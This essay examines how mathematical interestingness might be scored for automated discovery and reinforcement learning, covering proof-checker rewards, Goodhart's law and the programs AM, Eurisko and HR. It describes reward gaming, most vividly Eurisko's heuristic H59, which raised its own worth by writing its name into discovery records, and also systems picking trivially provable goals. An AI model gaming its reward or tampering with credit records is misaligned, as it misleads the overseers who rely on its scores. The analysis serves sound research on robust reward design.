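# Rewarding mathematical taste: how conjectures, definitions and theories might be scored, and how each score can be gamed

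## What a proof checker cannot score

Mathematical taste is the ability to pick problems, definitions and directions that later prove fruitful. Mathematicians use it to decide what to work on, and referees use it to decide what to publish. Since the 1970s, programmers have also tried to give computers some version of it, because a program that invents its own concepts and conjectures produces far more of them than anyone could want. Such a program needs an interestingness score to rank its output. Computers can now determine whether a proof is correct, but there is no agreed rule for judging whether the result was worth proving, and the proposed scores measure related properties instead.

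A theorem is a proved statement. A conjecture is a precise statement proposed as probably true but not yet proved. A definition fixes the meaning of a term and so decides what the theorems will be about. A theory is a connected body of definitions and theorems, and theory-building means making one that changes how people work in a subject.

One episode from number theory shows all of these. Van der Waerden proved in 1927 that if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced runs (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every finite length. Erdős and Turán conjectured in 1936 that no colouring is needed: any set making up a positive share of the whole numbers must contain such runs. Szemerédi proved this in 1975. In *What is good mathematics?*, Tao (2007) uses this story as his example of good mathematics and credits Erdős and Turán with taste for pursuing the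 question. The proofs had consequences that nobody could have predicted from the conjecture in 1936. The key lemma in Szemerédi's proof, which approximates any very large network by a simple model, turned out to have many uses elsewhere, and Furstenberg's later proof, which used the theory of dynamical systems, opened its own line of research.

### What the check certifies

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

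Accepting a machine-checked proof still requires some trust. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the makers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, lists two remaining assumptions: that the axioms of the logic are consistent, and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones meant to mislead, and advises extra precautions against the latter. That distinction matters more when the proof comes from a system trained to get proofs accepted. A person also still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. For the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out in November 2026, ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性* reports that checkers used two independent tools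 to compare the proved statement with the standard definition.

With those cautions, the certificate is about as good as certificates get. It also makes a very convenient training signal. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an attempt, some rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts like the successful ones become more probable. If a fixed check computes the number, people speak of a verifiable reward. For theorem proving the rule is short:

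R(s, p) = 1 if the checker accepts p as a proof of the statement s, and 0 otherwise.

According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google DeepMind converted about 80 million mathematical statements into formal code and trained AlphaProof on them by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking each logical step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved a problem that only 5 of 609 human contestants had solved. While it works on a hard problem, it also generates millions of similar problems and learns from them.

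The formula takes a statement and a proof, but the reward depends only on whether the proof is correct. A proof of Fermat's last theorem earns a reward of 1, and so does a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. This does no harm while people supply the statements, or while the system only invents variants of a problem that people chose. But if the system can choose its statements freely, the surest way to collect reward is to pick ones it can already prove.

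### A theory with nothing in it

Triviality is easy to spot in 2 + 2 = 4. It can hide better than that. Consider functions f on the interval from 0 to 1 for which some constant C satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|² for all x and y.

The condition resembles ones that analysts use constantly. With exponent 1 in place of 2, it is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply a function can climb, and exponents between 0 and 1 give the Hölder conditions. A student could build a theory on the squared version. The sum of two such functions is another one, and so is the product. Every such function is continuous, differentiable and integrable. Any infinite sequence of them with a common C and a common bound on their size has a subsequence that converges uniformly to a function of the same kind. These statements are all true, and Lean's kernel would accept a formal proof of each.

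If we divide the interval between x and y into n equal pieces, f changes by at most C(|x − y|/n)² across each piece, and so by at most C|x − y|²/n in total. Since n can be as large as we like, the total change must be zero, and f(x) = f(y). The whole theory is therefore about constant functions. *Analysis vs. Algebra; the brute-force attack* (2011), a teaching note from the University of Houston, remarks that the same is true for any exponent above 1.

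The formal libraries differ on whether to allow the squared condition. *Hölder continuous functions*, in Lean's library mathlib, allows any exponent from 0 upwards. Pardillo Laursen's *Theory Holder_Continuous*, a file for the proof assistant Isabelle, allows exponents only up to 1. Neither choice is a mistake. The Lean definition covers very general spaces, including ones with gaps, such as two isolated points, where many non-constant functions satisfy the squared condition. The limit in the Isabelle file reflects Pardillo Laursen's judgement about which cases are worth including, and Isabelle enforces it because Pardillo Laursen wrote it into the definition.

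A formal proof that all these functions are constant would also pass the check, and it would earn the same reward as each theorem it makes trivial. It would also make the next thousand theorems about the class very easy to prove, so a system rewarded for each accepted theorem would benefit from continuing to prove them. This argument concerns what the reward permits and does not describe an observed run.

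Mathematicians tell the same story about each other. *A Thesis to Forget* (2006) passes on a rumour from Robert Strichartz's textbook *The Way of Analysis* that a graduate student wrote a thesis on functions of this kind, with an exponent above 1, before a committee member asked what their derivative was. It is zero everywhere. The story is probably a legend. *A Mathematical Urban Legend* (2010) collects versions set at Harvard, MIT and Princeton in which the student's object turns out to be the empty set, a one-point space or an inconsistent system of axioms.

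A real case is milder and more instructive. *Almost-trivial theorems* (2026) relays what Jeremy Alm, of Lamar University, said on a podcast about his dissertation. His main result depended on an additional hypothesis, and about four years after he graduated, a Hungarian graduate student proved that the hypothesis holds only in trivial cases. Alm's theorem, which had earned him a doctorate, was correct, but it took further research to discover that it covered almost nothing.

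### What mathematicians have meant by worth

Henri Poincaré observed in *L'Invention Mathématique*, a chapter of *Science and Method* (1908), that anyone can combine known mathematical objects into new ones. The possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest, so invention consists in choosing. He thought the facts worth choosing were those that lead by analogy to a general law, or that reveal a kinship between things long known but wrongly believed to be unrelated. He wrote that the most fertile combinations often join distant fields, but that most combinations of very distant objects are sterile. A score for "distance between fields" would therefore reward many sterile combinations.

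Poincaré thought mathematicians make this choice with a sense of beauty that works like a delicate sieve. He doubted that a machine could ever apply its rules, because they are "felt rather than formulated". That objection is weaker now, since learned models routinely apply rules that nobody has formulated. But they need many examples labelled with the right answer, and it is far from obvious where those would come from for mathematical worth. Poincaré also noticed that when one of his sudden inspirations turned out false, it was nearly always an idea that would have been elegant had it been true. Ideas chosen by even a very good sense of beauty therefore still need to be proved.

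G. H. Hardy, the English number theorist, tried to name what the good choices have in common. He thought a serious theorem connects significant ideas, and that ideas are significant when they are general and deep. His example of an unserious theorem was that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers after 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits. Nothing follows from this fact, and it does not generalise. He also thought ideas could be too general, because a property shared by too many objects becomes insipid. He pictured depth as layers of ideas, each resting on the one below. The theorem that there are infinitely many primes is important but lies near the surface, while the law that governs how many primes there are below a given large number requires much deeper ideas. He considered depth related to difficulty, but some shallow statements are extremely hard to prove. Hardy also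 held that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness, so counting them measures seriousness indirectly.

Thurston (1993), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, argued that mathematicians succeed when they help other people understand mathematics better, not when they meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, though few doubted that it was. He also complained that the standard picture, in which mathematicians start from axioms and look for a deductive path to important statements, does not explain where the questions come from. The reward formula has the same gap, since it does not grade s.

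If Thurston is right, worth depends on the reader, so no one could measure it from the formal text alone. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes up Thurston's view and treats understanding as what we ultimately want from mathematics. Not everyone agrees with Thurston, and *As Thurston Says* contrasts his much-cited essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers in their work and describe a very different practice.

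Tao lists twenty-one kinds of good mathematics and ends the list with "etc." It includes problem-solving, technique, theory, insight, exposition, vision, rigour, beauty, depth, usefulness and taste, which he describes as choosing a research goal that is inherently interesting and bears on important topics. He sees no natural way to rank these qualities and no general agreement on their weights. The right weights, he argues, depend on the state of a field, since one field may need its open problems solved while another needs a framework to organise a clutter of results. This counts against any fixed scoring formula. But he also observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to produce good mathematics of other kinds, as Szemerédi's theorem did, and he tentatively conjectures from this that some universal notion of quality exists. If it does, a score for one quality could stand in for the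 others, at least for a while.

Brett Wick, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, gives the most usable working definition of taste in *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*. He calls it a learned and partly tacit model that predicts which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful, meaning that they will generate more mathematics, connect areas and last. Only later events can fully confirm these predictions, and people have passed taste on mainly through apprenticeship because it is partly tacit. Wick also thinks that part of taste is objective, and lists markers that a reader can look for in a text: unification of separate phenomena, a definition that seems inevitable in hindsight, openness to further work, a large yield from a simple idea, and transfer to other areas.

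Wick's evidence that machines can acquire taste comes from chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, revived positional sacrifices that strong players had long dismissed as unsound, and those players changed their judgement after studying its games. The example is good, but it supports slightly less than he concludes from it. A chess game ends, usually within hours, in a win, a loss or a draw, and that result is what players care about. AlphaZero could learn taste because the result eventually tested every judgement it made during the game. Mathematics has a similar final test for proofs, but conjectures and definitions depend on the verdict of later mathematicians, which may take decades.

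### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Instead of the verdict, designers use a proxy, a quantity they can measure now and hope will track what they want. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A noisy proxy needs a different repair from one that stops tracking the goal when it is optimized, though people often quote the law as if all proxies failed in the same way.

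An object's score S is its worth V plus an error E. Suppose first that E is plain noise, independent of V, and that both are normally distributed with the same spread. Then, on average, half of any score advantage is due to error, so an object that scores 4 units above average has an expected worth only 2 units above average. Choosing objects with higher scores still yields better objects on average, however high the scores go, and averaging several independent measurements reduces the error.

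Suppose that S matches V almost perfectly, except that one object in a thousand is degenerate, meaning that it is worthless but scores higher than every sound object. A random sample of 100 objects will contain no degenerate object about nine times in ten, so a test on such a sample will usually make the score look excellent. But if we generate 10,000 objects and keep the ten with the highest scores, the batch will contain ten degenerate objects on average, and they will rank first. Scoring the objects again does not help, because the error is the same every time. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse than one-off selection does, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. Degenerate objects grow from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and then to most of the output.

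The squared condition is a degenerate object in this sense. Counting proved theorems may be a tolerably good way to score the theories in a university library, because people seldom write a textbook about a class of objects without having some examples in hand. A program that doesn't look for examples first can keep proving theorems in the empty theory indefinitely.

Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it was meant to track, whether or not anyone intends to. People do this too. *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding* (2006) reproduces a passage in which Thurston says that his profession's strong emphasis on credit for theorems slows mathematical progress. Tao imagines fields that pursue one or two good qualities at the expense of the rest. In one, people generalise and refine results for their own sake and the subject drifts. Another fills up with astounding conjectures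 that nobody has any hope of proving. In others, people solve unrelated problems by ad hoc tricks, recast old results in ever more technical frameworks, or keep polishing the proofs of classical theorems. He calls these scenarios hypothetical and somewhat exaggerated, so they are not data, but each of these fields would do very well on some reasonable-looking score.

He also explains that real fields seldom end up there because mathematicians in neighbouring fields keep challenging them, and people with other ideas of quality keep joining. A training run on a single score has no such outside challenge unless its designers add one.

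### Three tests

Any proposed score must first be available when training needs it. Reinforcement learning uses an enormous number of rewards, and each has to arrive soon after the attempt it grades. Proof checking is easily fast enough, but fruitfulness, taken literally, takes too long to observe. Mathematicians took 39 years to prove the Erdős–Turán conjecture, and they may take a long time to restate a new result, find its right proof and absorb it into the standard theory, a process Tao calls canonicalization in a 2026 essay. Designers who want a quick reward therefore have to predict fruitfulness or replace it with something faster to measure.

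The next test is whether a score agrees with expert judgements of a set of conjectures, definitions or theories. Experts disagree among themselves about what counts, so a score can hardly agree with them better than they agree with one another. The result also depends heavily on the set. Mathematicians have already filtered published work by taste, so a score can look good on it simply because the bad work was left out. Proof checking fails this test because it gives every theorem a 1 and so cannot rank them.

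The remaining test is whether experts still agree with a score after a system has optimised it. Their agreement on a library of existing mathematics is weak evidence that they will, as the one-in-a-thousand example shows. Experts also need to judge what the system produces after training or selection has pushed the score up, especially the highest-scoring items. For some scores, researchers have done this or at least published enough output for others to do it. If nobody has yet optimised a score hard, the only evidence available is an argument that it can be gamed. This is weaker evidence than an observed failure, because a system may never find a way to game the score.

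## Hand-set worth scores in AM and Eurisko

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM (usually expanded as Automated Mathematician), a program that chose which mathematics to explore. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) wanted to model how a researcher comes up with new concepts and plausible conjectures, and he left out proof entirely. Since AM could not use proof to decide what to work on, it used numbers that Lenat had set by hand and rules that raised or lowered them as the program ran.

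### Concepts, tasks and worth

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, but no concept of number. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and one slot held a number called the concept's worth. Most slots were blank at the start. AM worked only by choosing a slot of some concept and trying to fill it in or check it.

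The definition slot held a short program that returned true or false for a given input. It was written in Lisp, a programming language built around lists. For the concept "set of sets", the program checked that the input was a set and that each of its members was a set. AM made new concepts by editing and combining these programs. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on AM's successor, gives the example of replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of "set of sets". AM would treat the new program as defining a meaningful concept, open a record for it and later look for examples.

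AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "fill in examples of sets", each with reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied to it. A heuristic is a rule of thumb with a condition and an action, and Lenat usually counted 243 of them in AM. Some heuristics generated tasks, and others created concepts or rated how interesting a concept was. One rule was that if ten times as many objects failed a test as passed it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting.

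AM discarded a new concept if its rules rated it uninteresting. It stored a mildly interesting one as an entry in another concept's slot, and gave a very interesting one its own record, with dozens of blank slots that created dozens of possible new tasks. A high score therefore led AM to work more on a concept, which produced more concepts like it.

### From sets to primes

*Results* (1978), a chapter of Lenat's account of AM, lists the tasks of one better-than-average run. AM first found many examples of sets and defined some specialised kinds of set. Work on one of these indirectly raised the worth of equality. AM then looked for pairs of equal objects and found very few, so its rule about rare successes led it to weaken the equality test. Most of the weaker tests were useless, but one, "same size", was true of any two collections with the same number of members.

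Another heuristic then led AM to look for a function that would turn same-size collections into equal ones. It built one that replaces every member of a collection with the symbol T, so that a collection of three things becomes T, T, T. The outputs were bags, collections where order does not matter but repeats count. These bags of Ts behave like the counting numbers, and were named "Numbers".

Arithmetic followed quickly, because AM already had operations on bags. Merging two bags of Ts is addition. If you replace each member of one bag with a copy of the other bag and merge the copies, you get multiplication. AM also reached multiplication by two other routes in the same run, including repeated addition.

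A heuristic that Lenat quotes in the thesis recommends considering the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication takes a number and returns all the ways of writing it as a product. AM merged these factorisations to get the number's divisors, and then sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. What happened next is the clearest use of the worth scores in the trace:

- AM found no numbers with zero divisors, and lowered the worth of that class.
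- It found only the number 1 with exactly one divisor, and lowered the worth of that class too.
- It found a fair number of examples with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, and raised the worth of that class.
- The numbers with exactly three divisors all turned out to be perfect squares. When AM took their square roots, every root was a prime, and AM raised worths again because of the match.

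The thesis also describes a more general route to the primes. When a function's values can be ordered, one heuristic is to examine the objects with extreme values. For the number of divisors, the low extreme gives the primes. The high extreme, which AM also proposed, gives numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, 24 and 60. Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these numbers in 1915, but Lenat had not known of them. He devoted an appendix of the thesis to them.

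Each number AM tried had exactly one factorisation into primes, and the user named the resulting conjecture the unique factorization theorem. AM treated sums in the same way, and the user named that conjecture after Goldbach, who had conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. However, the trace defines the inverse of addition as all bags of positive numbers with a given sum, and mentions no limit on the size of a bag. Read literally, AM's conjecture is only that every even number is a sum of primes, which is trivial because every even number is a sum of 2s. A footnote to the next step refers to sums of two primes, so the program may have had a restriction that the trace leaves out.

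The scoring rules were sensible, and looking for examples first would have protected AM against some empty theories. It would not have caught the functions satisfying the squared condition, because infinitely many constant functions satisfy it and AM would have found plenty of examples. Rewarding coincidences has a similar weakness. In the same run, AM found that an operation derived from addition was identical to one derived from multiplication. Both just put a single number in a bag, so the match revealed nothing about arithmetic. If a rule rewarded every such match, a program could raise its worth scores by building the same operation in many different ways. The trace doesn't show AM doing this, so the danger is hypothetical.

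### Where AM ran dry

Lenat's thesis reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems, but found no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own. It did inspire a couple of small pieces of new mathematics. *Results* says the rest of the output included several previously unknown concepts that "should have stayed that way". AM also made mistakes, such as conjecturing that if a product is a perfect square, then the numbers multiplied are all squares (2 × 8 = 16 is a counterexample). Lenat notes that this error did not harm the program.

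AM's ideas got worse the longer it ran. In the 1983 paper, Lenat explains that definitions grew from a couple of lines of Lisp to half a page as AM built new concepts on earlier ones. Random-looking edits often produced something meaningful when a definition was two lines long, but seldom when it was half a page. AM also could not write better heuristics for new subjects, so it had to explore primes using rules that Lenat had written with sets in mind.

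The worth numbers may have mattered less than one would expect. Lenat tested whether they had to be finely tuned, and he concluded more generally in his thesis that AM withstood many kinds of "de-tuning". This eases the worry that he chose the numbers to get the results he wanted, but it also raises the question of what produced the discoveries.

### The dispute over what did the work

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained in *AM*, a case study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat had presented AM as a large set of separate rules under a very simple control loop, but they found that the program did not match the published description. Some rules were not separate objects in the code, and some depended on the history of the run in ways that the simple loop did not explain. Others used terms that the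 thesis never defined, such as "structurally similar". Much of the discovery could have happened inside procedures that Lenat had not described.

Lenat conceded many of the details. He said there were about 150 separately coded rules, some of them very big, and that his write-up listed more because he had split single blocks of code into several rules. He maintained that the control loop was as he had described it and that the complications were in the rules. He also agreed with the broader point about how researchers should report AI programs.

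The critics also pointed to the role of the user, usually Lenat. One rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned. In the trace, the user named many concepts and supplied efficient methods for square roots, factorisations and divisors when AM's own were too slow. If naming a concept counted as mentioning it, Lenat would have steered the program towards each concept he recognised and named, adding a good deal of his own taste to AM's scores while it ran.

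The way Lenat made the heuristics is another reason for doubt. His thesis describes working backwards from known discoveries, writing a new rule whenever a step needed one, and then running the rules forwards. We should expect such rules to lead back to known mathematics. Lenat considered whether his heuristics merely encoded existing mathematics, and strongly believed that they did not. He had some evidence for this, because AM was almost as productive in plane geometry as in its original domain after he added a couple of dozen geometric concepts. But geometry is also old and well explored, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

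In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown replied by giving much of the credit to the programming language, Lisp. They accepted that any program generating enough short pieces of Lisp would produce some that an observer could read as sophisticated mathematical concepts. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful concepts have very short definitions in it, and small changes to one such definition often produce another useful concept. Lenat made the same argument in the 1983 paper, writing that AM's success now looked "much more like a fluke". He added that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM began with bags, the natural way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

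This explanation is convincing, and it considerably weakens the case for the worth scores. If a large share of the candidates are good, even a mediocre score will pick many good ones. An obvious test would keep the generator, replace the worths with random numbers and have someone other than the author judge the output. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. That is a little harsh on Lenat, who had at least tried altering the program. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) thought Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were unusual in a field that normally moved on after a handful of examples. But Haase also observed that AM had not fulfilled its promise, and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

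Later designers tried to rely less on hand-set numbers. HR computed its scores from measurable properties of concepts, and FERMAT used a score learned from textbook mathematics. Lenat's own next step was to let the program improve its heuristics.

### Eurisko and its changeable rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976. He first assumed that heuristics could be treated like mathematical concepts, so that AM's methods would discover new ones, but for years the results were terrible. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, one for its condition and one for its action, and editing a block that large nearly always ruined it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into many small slots, each with a narrow purpose, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Edits then began to produce useful rules.

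A heuristic in Eurisko was a record like any other, with its own worth from 0 to 1000, so heuristics could work on heuristics. In one case Lenat describes, a rule called H12 had often succeeded, so another rule proposed generalising it. A third rule then replaced an "and" in H12's condition with an "or". The new condition was met far more often, but the rule was actually relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition, became permanent.

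Eurisko kept separate scores for how good a thing was and how useful it had been to think about. For the naval war game Traveller, both scores for a weapon called the energy gun started at 500. Its worth as a weapon fell to 100 because, in simulated battles, enough armour made ships invulnerable to it. Its worth as a subject of study fell only to 400, after Eurisko had spent some time comparing it with other weapons without result.

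In mathematics, Eurisko began with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. In about 500 hours of running, it considered another thousand concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting by its own scores. Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed this, which is some evidence that the scores agreed with an expert. He doesn't say who inspected the concepts or whether they looked at the other 800. Of the 200, he counted 11 as valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory.

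Eurisko became famous for playing the game Traveller, in which players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat went through the results about every 12 hours of machine time, removing any of the program's rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to the program. He also wrote that Eurisko had found loopholes in the rulebook but had discovered very little about real naval design. When a hit struck a ship's crew, for example, the game's rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough to run the ship.

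### The rule that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. They monitored it closely and found that whenever some rule made a conjecture with high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This worked because Eurisko recorded where things came from. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* describes a slot in every record for its creator. At first these slots all held Lenat's name, but over time more and more held the names of heuristics. A heuristic that had helped to make good discoveries deserved a higher worth, and Eurisko chose the rule with the higher worth when two were otherwise equal. H59 added its own name to the records that counted as evidence of its usefulness.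 Accounts differ slightly. LessWrong says the rule listed itself as the creator of other useful heuristics, while Lenat's paper mentions conjectures.

H59 is an early example of gaming observed in a running system. Its worth was supposed to track how much it contributed to finding interesting things, but the score rose almost to its maximum even though the rule had contributed nothing to the finds credited to it. Eurisko generated many variations on its rules and favoured those that scored well, and one variation happened to score well by changing the records. Each new success by another rule gave H59 more false credit, so a longer run would not have corrected the score. Lenat found the problem by examining why the top-scoring item ranked so high.

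Lenat found this kind of cheating "particularly difficult" to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could also have altered any safeguard he wrote there. He eventually put a small amount of code in a "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify. This departed from his original design, which let the program change even its own control loop and did not distinguish ordinary rules from rules about rules.

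A second odd rule from the same period was that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, Eurisko picked that rule as one of the first to delete, which solved the problem without any repair.

Protecting the code stops a rule from falsely taking credit for discoveries, provided that the protected part includes the records of which rule discovered what. Lenat describes no test of how well this protection worked. It also leaves the scoring rules unchanged, so a heuristic could still gain worth without tampering by producing conjectures that those rules overrate, just as Eurisko benefited from a crew of 101 in Traveller without altering the rulebook.

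## Measurable properties of concepts and conjectures in HR and Graffiti

In the late 1990s Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh built HR, a program named after Hardy and Ramanujan. Like AM, it invented concepts and looked for conjectures about them, but it computed its scores from properties that anyone could check, such as how many examples a concept has or how many steps its definition takes. Their paper *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* counts 43 heuristics that AM used to rate concepts. Of these, 33 rated a concept as interesting because something related to it was interesting, which strengthened the user's influence on a run. HR's users chose a few settings beforehand and then left the program alone.

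Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, which dates from the 1980s, was narrower in scope than HR. It proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs and filtered out those that added nothing to its earlier ones. Mathematicians took much more interest in its output than in HR's.

### Tables and production rules

HR stores a concept as a definition together with a table of examples. In number theory it can start with a table of integers and their divisors, in which the number 4 has the rows (4, 1), (4, 2) and (4, 4). A production rule is a fixed operation that turns one or two old tables into a new one and writes the matching definition. In *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) build the primes with two rules. The "size" rule counts the divisors of each integer, which gives rows such as (4, 3) and (5, 2). The "split" rule then keeps only the integers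 whose count is 2.

That version of HR had seven general rules. Besides size and split, "exists" finds objects with at least one part of a given kind, "forall" finds objects whose parts are all of that kind, "negate" collects the rows missing from a table, "match" looks for equal entries, and "compose" combines two concepts. Colton and his colleagues added three rules for ordered objects such as integers. One of these finds the numbers that set a record. Applied to the count of divisors, it gives the numbers with unusually many divisors, which AM had already reached.

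HR finds conjectures by comparing tables. In group theory, which studies sets with a multiplication-like operation that has an identity and inverses, HR invented the concept of an element a with a∗a = a. Its table matched the table for the identity element, so HR conjectured that the two definitions were equivalent. A theorem prover called Otter proved this easily. When Otter failed on a conjecture, HR used another program, MACE, to look for a counterexample, and added any group that MACE found to its stored examples.

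A single concept can lead to around 20 new ones, and any two can combine into another. HR therefore needs a score to decide what to build on next.

### What HR measures

Colton, Bundy and Walsh, in *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, describe five measures of a concept:

- Parsimony is inversely proportional to the size of the concept's table, so a concept with few examples scores well.
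- Complexity, despite its name, rewards simple concepts. It is inversely proportional to the number of production steps in the definition, and serves as a rough guide to comprehensibility.
- Novelty is inversely proportional to the number of other concepts that sort the examples in the same way. The square numbers divide the integers into squares and non-squares, and their novelty falls each time another concept makes the same division.
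- Invariance applies when the user has supplied a target classification. It is the share of pairs that belong together which the concept does put together.
- Discrimination is the share of pairs that belong apart which the concept does separate.

HR rescales each measure to lie between 0 and 1, then adds them up with weights chosen by the user:

score(c) = w₁m₁(c) + w₂m₂(c) + … + wₖmₖ(c).

Theorems that mention a concept also raise its score. HR scores a theorem partly by its difficulty, measured by the length of Otter's proof, and partly by its surprisingness. When a theorem states that two definitions are equivalent, its surprisingness is the number of concepts used in only one of the definitions. HR can also account for productivity by rating each production rule by the average score of the concepts it has produced.

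Most of these measures have an obvious weakness. There are 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million, to divide the integers from 1 to 30 into two classes, and nearly all of them are arbitrary, yet each would get full marks for novelty the first time it appeared. Padding a definition can raise the surprisingness score. In a hypothetical example, "even, with at least one divisor" means the same as "even", but the extra condition brings more concepts into one of the definitions. HR blocked one trick of this kind by forbidding two negations in a row, and the complexity measure discourages long, roundabout definitions.

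### Applicability on the integers from 1 to 30

Applicability is the share of stored examples that satisfy a concept. On the integers from 1 to 30, the even numbers score 15/30 and the primes 10/30. The refactorable numbers, which are divisible by their own number of divisors, score 7/30 (1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24). "Not equal to 7" scores 29/30. A program that tried to maximise applicability would therefore rank "not equal to 7" above the other three, although it is the dullest, and would rank "equal to itself" higher still, because it scores 30/30.

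Rewarding low applicability instead does not help. HR's parsimony measure does this by favouring small tables, so "equal to 7", which has only one example, scores higher than the primes. Discovery programs have differed on which direction to reward. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might rate the even primes as interesting because 2 is the only one, while another rates them as dull for the same reason.

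Adding the two measures together is worse still. If a concept has *a* examples among the 30 integers, its applicability is *a*/30, and we can add a parsimony score of 1/*a*. "Equal to 7" then gets 1.03, "not equal to 7" gets 1.00, and the refactorable numbers get only 0.38. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the weighted sum curves upwards as a function of *a* and so is always highest at one end of the range, where the degenerate concepts are.

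We need a measure that depends on something else, such as the quality of what a program can prove about each concept. The theorem scores in the table below represent that quality and are invented for illustration.

| Concept | Applicability | Theorem score | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on applicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not equal to 7 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
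| Prime | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Refactorable | 0.23 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the primes rank first and the refactorable numbers second, which is sensible. But "not equal to 7" still ranks above the even numbers, and it ranks first once applicability has more than about 59 per cent of the weight. Someone who tries several weights and keeps the ones that put the primes first has used their own taste to choose them, but anyone who later reads "0.62" will see a measurement and can't tell how the weights were chosen.

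HR's users often set some weights to zero to avoid a conflict between measures, since novelty favours concepts that sort the examples in new ways, while invariance and discrimination favour one particular way. HR is therefore a reasonable tool for people who know what they are looking for, but they have to decide that for themselves. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, have a program learn the scoring function instead.

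### Did the scores improve the search?

Colton and colleagues tested the scores in nine two-hour sessions on three kinds of algebra. For each kind, they compared a search that built on the best-scoring concepts with a random search and an exhaustive one. They gave novelty 25 per cent of the weight and theorems 75 per cent, split equally between difficulty and surprisingness.

The scored search produced theorems with longer proofs in all three algebras. In group theory, the average proof length was 13.6 by Otter's measure, against 8.8 for the random search and 12.2 for the exhaustive one. In Robbins algebra it was 28.1, against 14.8 and 11.3. Colton and his colleagues concluded that the scores had improved the quality of the theories with respect to difficulty. That is fair, but difficulty was one of the things they had set the search to increase. The experiment shows that HR could raise its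 own score, which is little evidence that a mathematician would prefer the theorems. A long proof may also mean only that Otter missed a shorter one.

The random search did better than the scored search on surprisingness in every algebra (2.1 against 1.7 in group theory, for example), which is awkward because the score gave surprisingness as much weight as difficulty. Colton and his colleagues attribute this to random search exploring more widely and so finding more varied conjectures.

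HR also gave zero for difficulty to every conjecture that neither Otter nor MACE could settle. A program using this score would have given the Erdős–Turán conjecture zero for difficulty in 1936. Colton and his colleagues admitted that the unsettled conjectures were probably the most difficult and interesting, but HR had few ways to pursue them.

The target classifications worked better. Asked for a way to tell apart all the groups with up to six elements, HR found the function

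f(G) = the number of triples (a, b, c) in G with a∗b = c and b∗c = a.

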